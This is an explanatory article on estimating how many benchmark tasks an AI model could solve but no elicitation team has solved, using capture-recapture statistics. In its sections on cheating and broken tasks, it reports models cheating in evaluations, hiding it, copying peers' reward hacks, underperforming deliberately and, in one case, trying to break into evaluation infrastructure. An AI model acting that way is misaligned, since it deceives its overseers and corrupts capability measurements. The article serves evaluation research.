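# Estimating how many solvable tasks remain unsolved from the overlap between elicitation teams

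## What the overlap between teams can and cannot show

Evaluators find out what an AI model can do by giving it a list of tasks and counting the ones it solves. The count depends partly on the model and partly on elicitation, the work of getting the model's best performance through prompts, tools, scaffolding (the program that feeds the model information and carries out its actions), sampling or fine-tuning. When several teams elicit the same model on the same list, many teams get it to solve some tasks, only one team gets it to solve others, and some tasks remain unsolved. Ecologists and software inspectors use this kind of overlap to estimate how many animals or faults nobody has found. AI evaluators could use the same methods to estimate how many of the unsolved tasks the model could solve.

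### Why scores understate ability

Most elicitation techniques are fairly ordinary. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists techniques such as prompting the model to break a task down, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and picking the best of several answers. The institute cites research in which such techniques helped about as much as using five to twenty times more training compute.

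A team that skips elicitation work can badly misjudge a model. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives examples from computer security. On Meta's test suite CyberSecEval 2, success rates were first 5% on one type of memory attack and 24% on another. Google's Project Zero modified the agent and got 100% and 76%. On InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles, the original evaluators got up to 40%, and a later team that included Petrov and Volkov got 92% from GPT-4o after five weeks of work.

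Those results are old and had weak starting points, and the gap may have narrowed since. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives a range of 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o across published scaffolds on software tasks, but only 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. But large gaps still occur. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the much newer GPT-5.4 on a benchmark about reproducing scientific results, and it scored 94.9% with one scaffold and 51.3% with another.

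A single team's score is a lower bound on what the model can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) applies this to AI companies' own evaluations, since an outsider with a better scaffold, more compute or different hunches about the model can get a higher score. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outsiders have reportedly done this when testing the cyber abilities of some models. Petrov and Volkov propose having many teams compete, and they tried this at two hacking contests in 2025.

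When several teams attempt the same tasks, reporting only the best score leaves out tasks that only weaker teams solved. An experiment in *ReCreate* (2026) compares five scaffolds on the 300 software issues of SWE-bench Lite, all with GPT-4o as the model. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, while the union, meaning all issues that at least one scaffold solved, was 184. Only 52 issues were solved by all five.

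*ReCreate* attributes the 37 extra issues to the choice of scaffold, which probably overstates the scaffold's effect. Using five scaffolds also means making five attempts, and a second run of the best one might have solved some of the 37 by luck. There is a hint of the same problem in *Harness-Bench* (2026), where the union of two configurations beat the better one by 9.12 percentage points. The two differed on 56 tasks, and the same configuration won on only 21 of those when the evaluators averaged over nine other models. Some of the advantage must have come from luck or a quirk of the one model. This matters less for the estimators, because they treat every solve as a chance event. They work with the solve probability, which is the chance that a team drawn from the same pool solves a given task.

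The union can also miss solvable tasks, partly through bad luck on hard ones. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all of its eight runs. Each of those 83 tasks then got eight more runs with modified versions of the agent, which solved 7 of them at least once. The paper treats these late solves as what the unmodified agent would have produced with more tries, because a task that the agent solves one time in ten has a 43% chance of remaining unsolved after eight runs (0.9 to the eighth power). By the same arithmetic, five teams that each have a one-in-ten chance of solving a task will all miss it 59% of the time.

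The other reason is that the teams may all stop too early. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved around 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks only when they could use 10 million or more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on each, and a few tasks took up to 50 million. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that scores kept climbing well past the usual budgets in mathematics and terminal work, though much less so on medical questions. If every team works under the same small budget, they will all run out on the same long tasks, and adding a sixth team with that budget won't show that those tasks can be solved.

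For this reason, "solvable" from here on means that the model would solve the task under some elicitation within a stated budget.

### The pond

Suppose a biologist nets 50 fish from a pond, marks them and puts them back. The next day she nets 40 fish. If 20 of them are marked, the first catch was about half the fish in the pond, so the pond holds about 100. If only 4 are marked, the first catch was about a tenth of the fish, so the pond holds about 500.

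To estimate the population, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator multiplies the sizes of the two catches and divides by the number of fish in both. It assumes that fish marked in the first catch are as common in the second catch as in the whole pond. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) explains how the idea applies to people looking for faults in a document, and it applies to elicitation in much the same way.

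| In the pond | In a software inspection | In elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | Fault | Solvable task |
| Trapping occasion | Inspector | Team |
| Capture | Finding the fault | Solve |
| Marked animal in a later catch | Fault that a second inspector also finds | Task that a second team also solves |
| Capture probability | Detection probability | Solve probability |
| Animals that escaped every trap | Faults that every inspector missed | Hidden tasks |

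Nadgir and colleagues give enough detail to try this out. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of their 39 tasks with a scaffold called CORE-Agent and also 32 with one called OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 tasks. Each scaffold must therefore have solved 6 that the other missed, which leaves 26 that both solved. The estimate is 32 × 32 / 26, or about 39.4 solvable tasks. The true answer is 39, since a third scaffold solved the one task the other two had missed. This match is almost no evidence that the method works, because the two scaffolds had already solved 38 of the 39 tasks between them, so the true answer could only be 38 or 39.

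The analogy also assumes that no fish enter or leave the pond between catches. For elicitation, this means that every team must face the same model, tasks and budget. An unannounced model update partway through would break this assumption. The teams' results should also be independent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) requires an independent replication to start again from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Two teams that share a prompt library don't meet this strict standard.

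The method also assumes that every task is equally easy to solve. Briand and colleagues single out this assumption as needing the most attention, and it is plainly false for AI tasks. Most teams will solve the easy tasks, which increases the overlap and usually makes the estimated number of solvable tasks too low.

### Three kinds of unsolved task

*Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite* (2026) pools the results of three scaffolds on 2,929 tasks. All three failed on the same 2,170 tasks, and these failures could have quite different explanations.

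Some of the unsolved tasks may be hidden tasks, which are solvable but which no team has solved yet. Others are beyond this model, which could not solve them with any elicitation within the budget. Some may be broken, with a wrong answer key, an impossible setup or a question nobody could understand.

Broken tasks are common enough to matter. In the 45 tasks of the original CORE-Bench Hard, Nadgir and colleagues found 15 task-level errors, including incorrect answers, malformed questions and unsolvable tasks. Finding them took strong agents, because weaker ones never got far enough to run into the errors. *X-Coder* (2026) also uses strong models to detect broken tasks. When GPT-5 at high effort wrote solutions to a set of machine-generated programming problems, it passed fewer than a fifth of the test cases on about 3% of the problems. *X-Coder* describes these problems as possibly ambiguous,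 unsolvable or mislabelled. An older model, DeepSeek's R1, did that badly on 13%, presumably because most of the additional problems were just too hard for it. A strong model's failure is therefore better evidence of a broken task than a weaker model's.

The overlap between teams provides evidence only about the hidden tasks. A task that is broken or beyond the model has a solve probability of zero, so it doesn't affect the overlap. The exception is a broken task that lets a model score without doing the work. Nadgir and colleagues found exploitable shortcuts in 20 tasks, and false solves of that sort would enter the union like any other. The estimate also gives only the number of hidden tasks, so if it came out at 15 among 100 unsolved tasks, nobody would know which 15 they were.

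Failures also provide direct evidence about whether a model has an ability, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives a formula for how strong that evidence is. Let q₁ be the chance that one attempt succeeds if the model has the ability, and q₀ the chance if it does not. Then n independent failures multiply the odds that the model has the ability by ((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))ⁿ. For a task that is either solvable or impossible, q₀ is zero. Five failures then cut the odds to about 3% of what they were if q₁ is one half, but only to 59% if q₁ is one tenth.

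Nobody knows q₁ for a task that nobody has solved. The paper suggests a positive control, which tests the same procedure on a reference model known to have the ability. The overlap between teams gives more indirect evidence. If many tasks were each solved by exactly one team, then low solve probabilities must be common on this list, and there are probably more such tasks that no team happened to solve. If nearly every team solved nearly every solved task, there is less reason to expect many such unsolved tasks. This inference from solved tasks to unsolved ones can fail, because a list might contain a batch of easy tasks, a batch of extremely hard but solvable ones, and nothing in between.

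The estimate can also fail because of who the teams are. A task might need a trick that nobody in this pool of teams would think of. Such a task is solvable by the definition above, but the pool has zero probability of solving it, so the estimators miss it. They also miss tasks on which a model deliberately underperforms and fools every team in the same way. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in a related setting in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*: their estimate covers what their own sampling process has not yet drawn, but not what another process might find. It is therefore safest to read any estimate as what more teams like these would eventually solve.

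Unlike a biologist estimating how many fish are in a pond, an evaluator has the advantage of starting with a complete list, the benchmark's tasks. In the *ReCreate* experiment, 184 of the 300 issues were solved at least once, which left 116 unsolved. Anywhere from none to all of those 116 could be solvable, and that number is what has to be estimated. Ecologists use occupancy models for a similar problem, when they visit a fixed set of sites and may overlook a species that is there.

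Software testers face the same problem. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) describes a researcher whose testing tool has covered 60% of a program's branches after a week. She can count the branches, but some may be impossible to reach with any input, so she cannot tell whether the tool has already covered every reachable branch.

### Where the method comes from

The Danish biologist C. G. J. Petersen marked plaice in the 1890s, and in 1930 Frederick Lincoln used the leg bands that hunters sent back to estimate the number of ducks in North America. A second line of work began with Alan Turing's codebreaking in the Second World War. His colleague I. J. Good published the result in 1953, and *An interpretable Good--Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) summarizes it: the chance that the next draw is new is roughly the number of things seen exactly once, divided by the number of draws so far. In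 1976 Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted used related methods to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew but never wrote down.

Programmers took up the fish-marking idea in the 1970s. According to Briand and colleagues, Mills (1972) planted errors in a program and measured what share of them the testers found. Critics objected that planted errors are much easier to find than natural ones. Basin (1973) avoided the problem by using two testers and treating the errors the first one found as the marked ones. Eick and colleagues applied the method to design inspections in 1992. They had no document with a known number of faults, so they checked the estimates by asking the inspectors, who thought they were about right. Later experiments used documents whose faults were known. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) reviewed the field in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*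 and found many studies that evaluated the estimators but little experience with using them. Böhme extended the approach in 2018 to fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks.

Researchers next applied these methods to language models. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), Li, Xin and colleagues repeatedly asked models to name mathematical theorems. One version of ChatGPT named 702 distinct theorems, and the researchers used the rare answers to estimate that it could name about 1,189. *UCS* (2026) uses a similar estimator to choose which examples to put in a prompt. Spangher and colleagues come closest to elicitation. They draw on three sources to collect prompt fragments that improve a fixed model's performance, and estimate how many useful fragments they have not yet found.

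None of these studies counts tasks across teams. As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply the estimators to several teams eliciting one fixed model. Evidence on how well the estimators would work in that setting therefore has to come mostly from software inspection and other neighbouring fields.

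## Building the table of teams and tasks

All the estimators start from a solve table, which has one row per task and one column per team. A cell holds 1 if the team solved the task and 0 if not. The arithmetic that follows is easy, and most mistakes happen earlier, in deciding which cells get a 1.

### An invented example

Suppose five teams independently elicit one model on a list of 100 tasks. On 40 easy tasks, each team has a solve probability of 0.8. On 40 hard tasks it has a solve probability of 0.1, and the last 20 tasks are impossible. If tasks 1 to 40 are the easy ones and 81 to 100 the impossible ones, six rows of the table might look like this:

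| Task | Team A | Team B | Team C | Team D | Team E | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 23 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 38 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 61 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 74 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The frequency counts come from the row totals. f1 is the number of rows that add up to 1, f2 is the number that add up to 2, and so on. Task 61 adds one to f1 and task 38 adds one to f2. Tasks 74 and 92 both have all-zero rows, even though the model could solve 74 and could never solve 92. So the number of all-zero rows is not f0, the number of hidden tasks.

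The expected counts come from the binomial formula. If a task has solve probability p, the chance that exactly k of the five teams solve it is C(5,k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁻ᵏ, where C(5,k) is the number of ways to pick k teams out of five. A hard task has p = 0.1, so the chance that exactly one team solves it is 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.33, and about 13 of the 40 hard tasks should have exactly one solver.

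| Teams that solved the task | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Impossible tasks | All tasks, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 23.6 | 20 | 44 |
| 1 (f1) | 0.3 | 13.1 | 0 | 13 |
| 2 (f2) | 2.0 | 2.9 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 (f3) | 8.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 (f4) | 16.4 | 0.0 | 0 | 16 |
| 5 (f5) | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0 | 13 |

The union is 56 tasks, which leaves 44 unsolved, and 24 of those are hidden. A real evaluator would see only the last column. The row totals and the column totals must add up to the same number, which gives a quick check for typing errors. The five teams solve 36 tasks each on average, or 180 in total, and the counts give 13 + 10 + 27 + 64 + 65 = 179, which is one lower because of rounding.

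Nearly all the tasks in f1 are hard, and so are the hidden tasks. Broadly, a higher f1 raises the estimated number of hidden tasks and a higher f2 lowers it.

### The same model, tasks and budget

The pond estimate assumed that the pond held the same fish on both days, which ecologists call closure. A solve table is closed if the same tasks were solvable for every team. Suppose that only team E gets an updated model, which reliably solves five of the 20 tasks that the original model can't do. All five enter the table as tasks with one solver, so f1 rises from 13 to 18 while f2 stays at 5. This raises the estimate of hidden tasks, although the original model can't solve any more tasks than before.

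Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) pooled 127 runs of several models on 290 difficult mathematics problems and sorted the runs into six batches. Of the 165 problems solved at least once, 25 were solved in only one batch each. ChatGPT Agent, the only model in the pool with web search, accounted for 14 of those 25. If the batches were teams, more than half of f1 (the number of tasks solved by exactly one team) would come from the one team with an extra tool.

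The table should therefore name the exact model version. When the evaluation group METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to both the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably with fewer safeguards. Results from the two don't belong in the same table. Fine-tuning is harder to handle because it counts as elicitation but also changes the model, so the budget has to set how much of it a team may do. The second contest of the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO2) had no such limit. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict computing budget of five hours on four graphics cards, but teams could bring their own models, and the winners had trained theirs on 2.2 million worked solutions. A table of AIMO2 teams therefore describes what all their models together could do.

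Budgets are easy to specify badly. When Epoch AI gave GPT-5 ten times its usual token budget, its score rose from 25% to 29%. Some of that gain was probably luck, because GPT-5 had hit the old limit on only 3% of problems. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes a system from the third olympiad contest, AIMO3, that had five hours on one graphics card and took a majority vote among several attempts at each problem. With a small model, going from 8 attempts to 32 lowered the average score from 31 to 26 out of 50, because each attempt got less time. A budget that limited only the number of attempts would not account for this effect. The paper also cites a finding that competition for shared hardware can shift scores by about 6 percentage points.

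If some teams have smaller budgets than others, they will fail long tasks that teams with larger budgets solve, which moves those tasks from f3 and f2 towards f1. Repairing a task halfway through causes a similar problem because the early teams' zeros refer to the unrepaired version, so those teams need to try the task again.

### What one column stands for

A team here is a group that made its own choices about prompts, tools and scaffolding. Leaderboard names don't reliably identify such groups. Nitarach built on a pipeline that another contestant had written, and also found a public notebook with the same configuration as one of the paper's experiments. The paper counts that notebook's score as a third run of the experiment, which seems right, and a solve table should likewise count it as another run of the same team.

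If someone enters team E's column twice, every task that only E solved appears to have two solvers. In the example, f1 falls from 13 to 11 and f2 rises from 5 to 6, so the estimate of hidden tasks is too low. Merging two separate teams also distorts the counts. If D and E become one column, f1 rises to 14 and f2 to 7, mainly because tasks that D, E and one other team solved now have two solvers instead of three.

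The next choice is whether a column holds one run, the team's best submission, or everything the team ever solved, which can differ a lot. Nitarach submitted one unchanged system 21 times and got scores from 34 to 42 out of 50, with a mean of 39.3. When the contest's organisers ran the same underlying model on the private set, it solved on average about 45.5 of the 50 problems at least once with 20 attempts per problem, and about 49 with 100 attempts.

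Those last two figures also use a looser definition of a solve, which counts a correct answer even if a majority vote would have chosen a more common wrong one. Either definition is reasonable, but all the columns should use the same one.

Using the best submission is the worst of the three options, because it picks the luckiest run and ignores tasks that the team solved only in other runs. Moshkov and colleagues could submit only once a day, and their scores varied so much that their best submission depended partly on luck. They never got a high score from a later model that was much better in their own tests.

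The table can record either one run that each team names in advance or every solve from a fixed number of runs per team, but the two rules give different tables. If each team in the example gets three independent runs and keeps every solve, f1 rises from 13 to 15, f2 from 5 to 11 and the union from 56 to 72, with only 8 solvable tasks still unsolved. This table is correct for three times the budget. It would be a mistake to give some teams three runs and others one. It's best to save the result of every run so that anyone can rebuild the table under either rule.

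### Blanks and zeros

If a team never tried a task, its cell should be blank rather than 0. Public leaderboards often don't show the difference. If each team in the example skips a random quarter of the list and the evaluator fills the gaps with zeros, f1 rises only from 13 to 14, but f2 rises from 5 to 11, because many easy tasks lose one or two recorded solvers. The union drops to about 53.

However, teams skip tasks that look difficult or expensive, rather than skipping at random. If every team skips half of the hard tasks and none of the easy ones, f1 falls to 8 and f2 to 3. So blanks can move f1 in either direction, and there is no standard correction for zeros that should have been blanks. The evaluator can restrict the counts to tasks that every team tried, or use an occupancy model, which can handle blanks.

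Running out of time counts as a failure, since the budget is part of what "solvable" means. If the grading program crashed, the cell should be blank until someone reruns the program.

### Lucky guesses

A team can also get a 1 by guessing the answer without solving the task. When few teams take part, usually only one of them will have made a given correct guess. In the table, this looks the same as a hard task that only one team could solve, so it adds to f1 and inflates the estimate.

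More than 2,000 teams entered AIMO2, and the organisers warned that some of the answers credited to them may have been guesses. The number of correct guesses depends on how many answers were possible. According to a contestant's notes, *Data Understanding* (2024), each answer in the first olympiad contest was a non-negative integer that entrants had to report modulo 1000, so there were 1,000 possible answers. If AIMO2 used the same format, a random guess had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

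Five guessing teams would hardly matter, because with a 0.1% chance of success per guess, they would get about 0.2 lucky hits in total even if they all guessed on all 44 unsolved tasks in the invented example. If 2,000 teams guessed on an impossible problem, the expected number of hits would be 2, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Out of ten impossible problems, eight or nine would join the union, but only about three would count toward f1, because the others would have several lucky solvers. If only 200 teams guessed, the chance of at least one hit would be 18%, and most problems with a hit would count toward f1.

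Real guesses are not spread evenly over the range. Nitarach's system, for example, answered 0 whenever it had almost run out of time. If many teams did the same, a problem whose true answer was 0 would seem quite easy. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that if a problem asked for a proof, he would give no marks for an answer alone, especially a small number. He thought a correct answer was worth something in the olympiad contests because the answer itself was supposed to be hard to get.

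Epoch AI counts a problem as solved if any run ever got it right, and notes that this works only where guessing scores about zero, as on FrontierMath, whose answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions. On a multiple-choice test with four options, five guessing teams would together get 15 of the example's 20 impossible tasks right by chance, adding 8 to f1 and 5 to f2. The simplest protection is to have each team rerun the tasks that it alone solved. The example has only 13 of these, and a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right will almost never be right twice.

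### Cheating

Rerunning doesn't help against cheating, because the model may cheat again. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. Every model AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time, commonly by searching the internet for solutions or probing the evaluation software for the answer. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information it was not meant to have.

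Cheating rates vary widely between models. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), which covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

To see what such rates could do, suppose each team in the invented example has that chance of cheating on an impossible task, and every cheat fools the grader:

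| Cheating rate | Added to f1 | Added to f2 | Added to the union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| 8.0% | 5.7 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| 62.8% | 1.2 | 4.1 | 19.9 |

These numbers are only illustrative, because Gray Swan measured cheating in its own scenarios, which included deleting another team's files to free up space, and a grader would catch some cheats. The middle rate distorts f1 the most. At the highest rate, nearly all the impossible tasks enter the union, and most of them seem to have three or four solvers. Every column uses the same model, so if that model has a strong tendency to cheat, several teams can appear to solve the same impossible task, and checking only tasks with one solver would miss most of the cheating.

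Cheats can also spread between agents. In the experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), AI agents could see each other's submissions. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated too, and most copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. If teams let their agents read a shared forum or code repository, the same exploit could appear in several columns.

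Evaluators then have to decide how to score a run in which the model cheated. This choice changed METR's estimate of the length of software task, measured in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating runs counted as failures, over 270 hours when they counted as successes, and 71 hours when they were excluded. Excluding them also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

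When a model uses a shortcut to pass a task, the solve table can record a 1, a 0 or a blank. A 1 is clearly wrong. A 0 may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task properly without the shortcut, and a blank loses information. If the budget allows, the best option is to remove the shortcut and run the task again.

All of this requires finding the cheats, which AISI does by reviewing transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. It found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when a model takes one. This measures the model's tendency to cheat, but it doesn't detect the use of any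 other shortcuts.

### Broken tasks

Cheating is more likely to matter on broken tasks, because no legitimate solution can pass. AISI once misconfigured a cyber task so that it was impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

More often, a broken task just sits in the table as a row of zeros. The best evidence on how common this is comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software issues, and experts had already screened them for flaws in 2024. OpenAI audited the 138 issues that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers looked at each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 issues:

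- 49 had tests that were too narrow and demanded details of the implementation that a correct solution need not share.
- 26 had tests that were too wide and checked for features that the description never mentioned.
- 7 had other problems.

So an evaluator who took those 138 issues as a list of the model's weaknesses would have been wrong about most of them, since at most 56 were sound. We can't tell from the audit how many of the other 362 issues have flaws, because OpenAI checked only the ones that were difficult for o3.

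In the invented example, suppose 12 of the 20 impossible tasks turn out to be broken. Removing them shortens the list to 88 tasks and the unsolved part from 44 to 32. It doesn't change f1, f2, the union or the 24 hidden tasks. But hidden tasks now make up 75% of the unsolved ones instead of 55%, and the upper bound on solvable tasks drops from 100 to 88.

Some broken tasks have a solve probability above zero. One of the narrow tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description. A correct solution can pass only if the model happens to choose that name, which makes an easy task look hard. If tests like that cut the solve probability of ten easy tasks in the example from 0.8 to 0.1, f1 rises from 13 to 17 and f2 barely changes.

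A model can also pass a flawed test from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Every team eliciting that model could draw on the same memory, so several teams could easily solve such a task.

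For that reason an audit should cover the unsolved tasks and some of the solved ones, starting with those in f1. The auditors should remove a task only if they find a defect in it. If they drop tasks because no team could solve them, they will remove the hidden tasks that the estimate is supposed to count.

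## Estimating the total number of solvable tasks

Once the solve table is ready, the arithmetic is short, but the estimate depends heavily on the choice of formula. In the invented example, 80 of the 100 tasks are solvable, and five teams solved 56 of them between them. Standard formulas applied to that table give estimates of the solvable total from 56 to 78.

### Two teams

Suppose the first team solved n1 tasks, the second solved n2, and both solved m of the same ones. N is the unknown number of solvable tasks. As with the marked fish, if the second team's solves are a fair sample of the solvable tasks, the first team's share of them (m / n2) should be about the same as its share of the whole lot (n1 / N). Setting the two shares equal gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimator:

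m / n2 = n1 / N, so N = n1 × n2 / m

It's often more convenient to estimate the number of unsolved tasks directly. If the first team alone solved b tasks, the second alone solved c, and both solved m, then subtracting all the solved tasks from the estimated total leaves b × c / m.

The formula works well on one set of human test results. ARC-AGI-1 is a benchmark of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that two people tried the 100 tasks of the original private test set, scored 97% and 98%, and together solved all of them. The overlap was therefore 97 + 98 − 100 = 95 tasks. The formula gives an estimate of 97 × 98 / 95, or 100.06, solvable tasks, and the true number was 100.

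This is a very easy case for estimation. If one tester misses 3% of the tasks and the other independently misses 2%, both will miss only 0.06% of them, which leaves almost no missed tasks to estimate. The overlap also has little room to vary. With scores of 97 and 98 on a list of 100 tasks, it must be 95, 96 or 97, so the estimate must fall between 98 and 100.06.

If two teams each solve 30 out of 100 solvable tasks, they should have about 9 in common, but chance will typically move that number by 2 in either direction. An overlap of 7 gives an estimate of 129 solvable tasks, and an overlap of 11 gives 82.

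Small overlaps cause trouble because m is in the denominator. They also make the estimate too high on average, since an unluckily small overlap raises it more than an equally lucky large one lowers it. D. G. Chapman published a correction in 1951:

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

The usual estimate of its variance is

(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)]

and the square root of that is the standard error. With a large overlap the correction hardly matters. The ARC estimate is still 100.06, with a standard error of 0.26. In the pond with catches of 50 and 40 fish, 20 marked fish give 98.6 instead of 100. But if only 4 fish are marked, the estimate drops from 500 to 417, with a standard error of 152.

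If the teams solved no tasks in common, the Lincoln-Petersen formula divides by zero. Chapman's version still gives an estimate, though not a very useful one. For two teams that each solved ten tasks with no overlap, it would be 120 with a standard error of 78.

### What the two-team estimate assumes

The standard reference on these methods is Otis, Burnham and colleagues (1978), in *Statistical Inference from Capture Data on Closed Animal Populations*. Its simplest model has four assumptions, which look like this for teams and tasks:

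- The same tasks are solvable for both teams.
- The evaluator can match up the tasks in the two columns. This replaces the assumption that animals don't lose their marks.
- The table records every solve correctly.
- Every solvable task has the same solve probability for every team, and one team's solve doesn't affect another team's chances.

Errors in matching or recording usually make the estimate too high. If both teams solved a task but the table shows only one of the solves, the recorded overlap is too small.

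With two teams, a slightly weaker version of the last assumption is enough. If the teams work independently, only one of them needs to be equally likely to solve every solvable task, because that team's solves are then a fair sample of those tasks.

The teams don't need to be equally good, either. Otis and colleagues derive the Lincoln-Petersen formula from a model in which each trapping occasion has its own capture probability, although Briand and colleagues list equal inspectors among its assumptions. If the teams were equal, the best estimate would be (n1 + n2)² / (4m). For the ARC testers that gives 100.07, which is practically the same as the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. But if a strong team solves 90 of 100 solvable tasks and a weak one solves 10, with 9 in common, Lincoln-Petersen gives the correct answer of 100, while the equal-teams formula gives 278.

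Differences in task difficulty are a more serious problem. In the invented example, any two teams solve 36 tasks each on average and have 26 in common, nearly all of them easy. The true total is 80, but Lincoln-Petersen gives 49.8, and Chapman's version gives 49.7 with a standard error of 2.6, for a 95% interval of roughly 45 to 55. The standard error covers only random sampling variation, and only if the method's assumptions hold. They don't hold here, so a narrow interval doesn't show that the estimate is close to the true total.

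### Models for more than two teams

With more teams, an evaluator can relax some of the assumptions. Otis and colleagues name their models after what makes the capture probability vary, with t for time (the trapping occasion) and h for heterogeneity among the animals. In elicitation, each team is a trapping occasion and each task is an animal.

| Model | What varies | Solve probability of task i for team j | What the estimate uses |
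|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Nothing | p | The union and the total number of solves |
| Mt | Teams | pⱼ | The union and each team's number of solves |
| Mh | Tasks | pᵢ | The frequency counts |
| Mth | Teams and tasks | pᵢ × pⱼ | No satisfactory estimator in 1978 |

Mth is the most realistic of the four models for AI tasks. Otis and colleagues had no estimator for it, but Briand and colleagues later used one that the statistician Anne Chao had derived.

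Another model, Mb, describes animals that become easier or harder to catch after being caught once. Briand and colleagues leave it out because it depends on the order of the trapping occasions, and inspectors have no natural order. Teams that work at the same time don't have one either. But if teams work one after another and can see which tasks earlier teams solved, a first solve could make later solves more likely, and none of the four models in the table would describe that.

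For M0 and Mt, the standard approach is maximum likelihood, which picks the value of N that makes the observed table most probable. If S is the union and there are t teams, the approximate solution for Mt satisfies

1 − S/N = (1 − n1/N) × (1 − n2/N) × … × (1 − nₜ/N)

The left side is the share of solvable tasks that nobody solved. Each bracket on the right is one team's estimated chance of missing a task, so the right side is the chance that every team misses it. With two teams, the equation simplifies to N = n1 × n2 / m, so Lincoln-Petersen is the two-team case of Mt. With three or more teams, N has no such simple formula, and a computer has to search for it.

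In the invented example, suppose four teams solved 36 tasks each and the fifth solved 35, for the 179 solves in the rounded table. At N = 56, the left side is 0 and the right side is about 0.006. At N = 57, the left side is 0.018 and the right side is 0.007. The two sides are equal at about N = 56.4. M0, which replaces each team's number of solves with the average, also gives 56.4.

Under these models, the estimated number of hidden tasks is less than 0.5, but the true number is 24. The most likely whole-number value of N under M0 is 56, which means no hidden tasks. The standard error is only 0.6. These results follow from treating all tasks alike. If every team had a 63% chance of solving each solvable task, all five would miss a given task only about 0.6% of the time.

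The estimate is close to the true number when the assumptions hold. Otis and colleagues simulated 100 animals, each with a 50% chance of capture on each of five occasions. The traps caught 98 different animals, and the M0 estimate was 102. They also simulated 400 animals with unequal chances of capture, which is a bit like the mix of easy and hard tasks here. Half the animals had a 5% chance, a quarter had 15% and a quarter had 50%. The average Mt estimate for these 400 animals was 228.

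### Chao's lower bound

It would be better to let each task have its own solve probability, as in Mh. But then there are as many unknown probabilities as tasks, including the tasks nobody has solved, so likelihood methods can't estimate N without assuming how the probabilities are distributed. Chao avoided this assumption by using the frequency counts to estimate a minimum for the number of hidden tasks, since the counts can't determine the number itself.

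The proof in Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao’s inequality*, needs only the binomial formula and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Let pᵢ be the solve probability of solvable task i, the same for every team, and let Σ mean a sum over all the solvable tasks. The expected numbers of tasks with zero, one and two solvers are:

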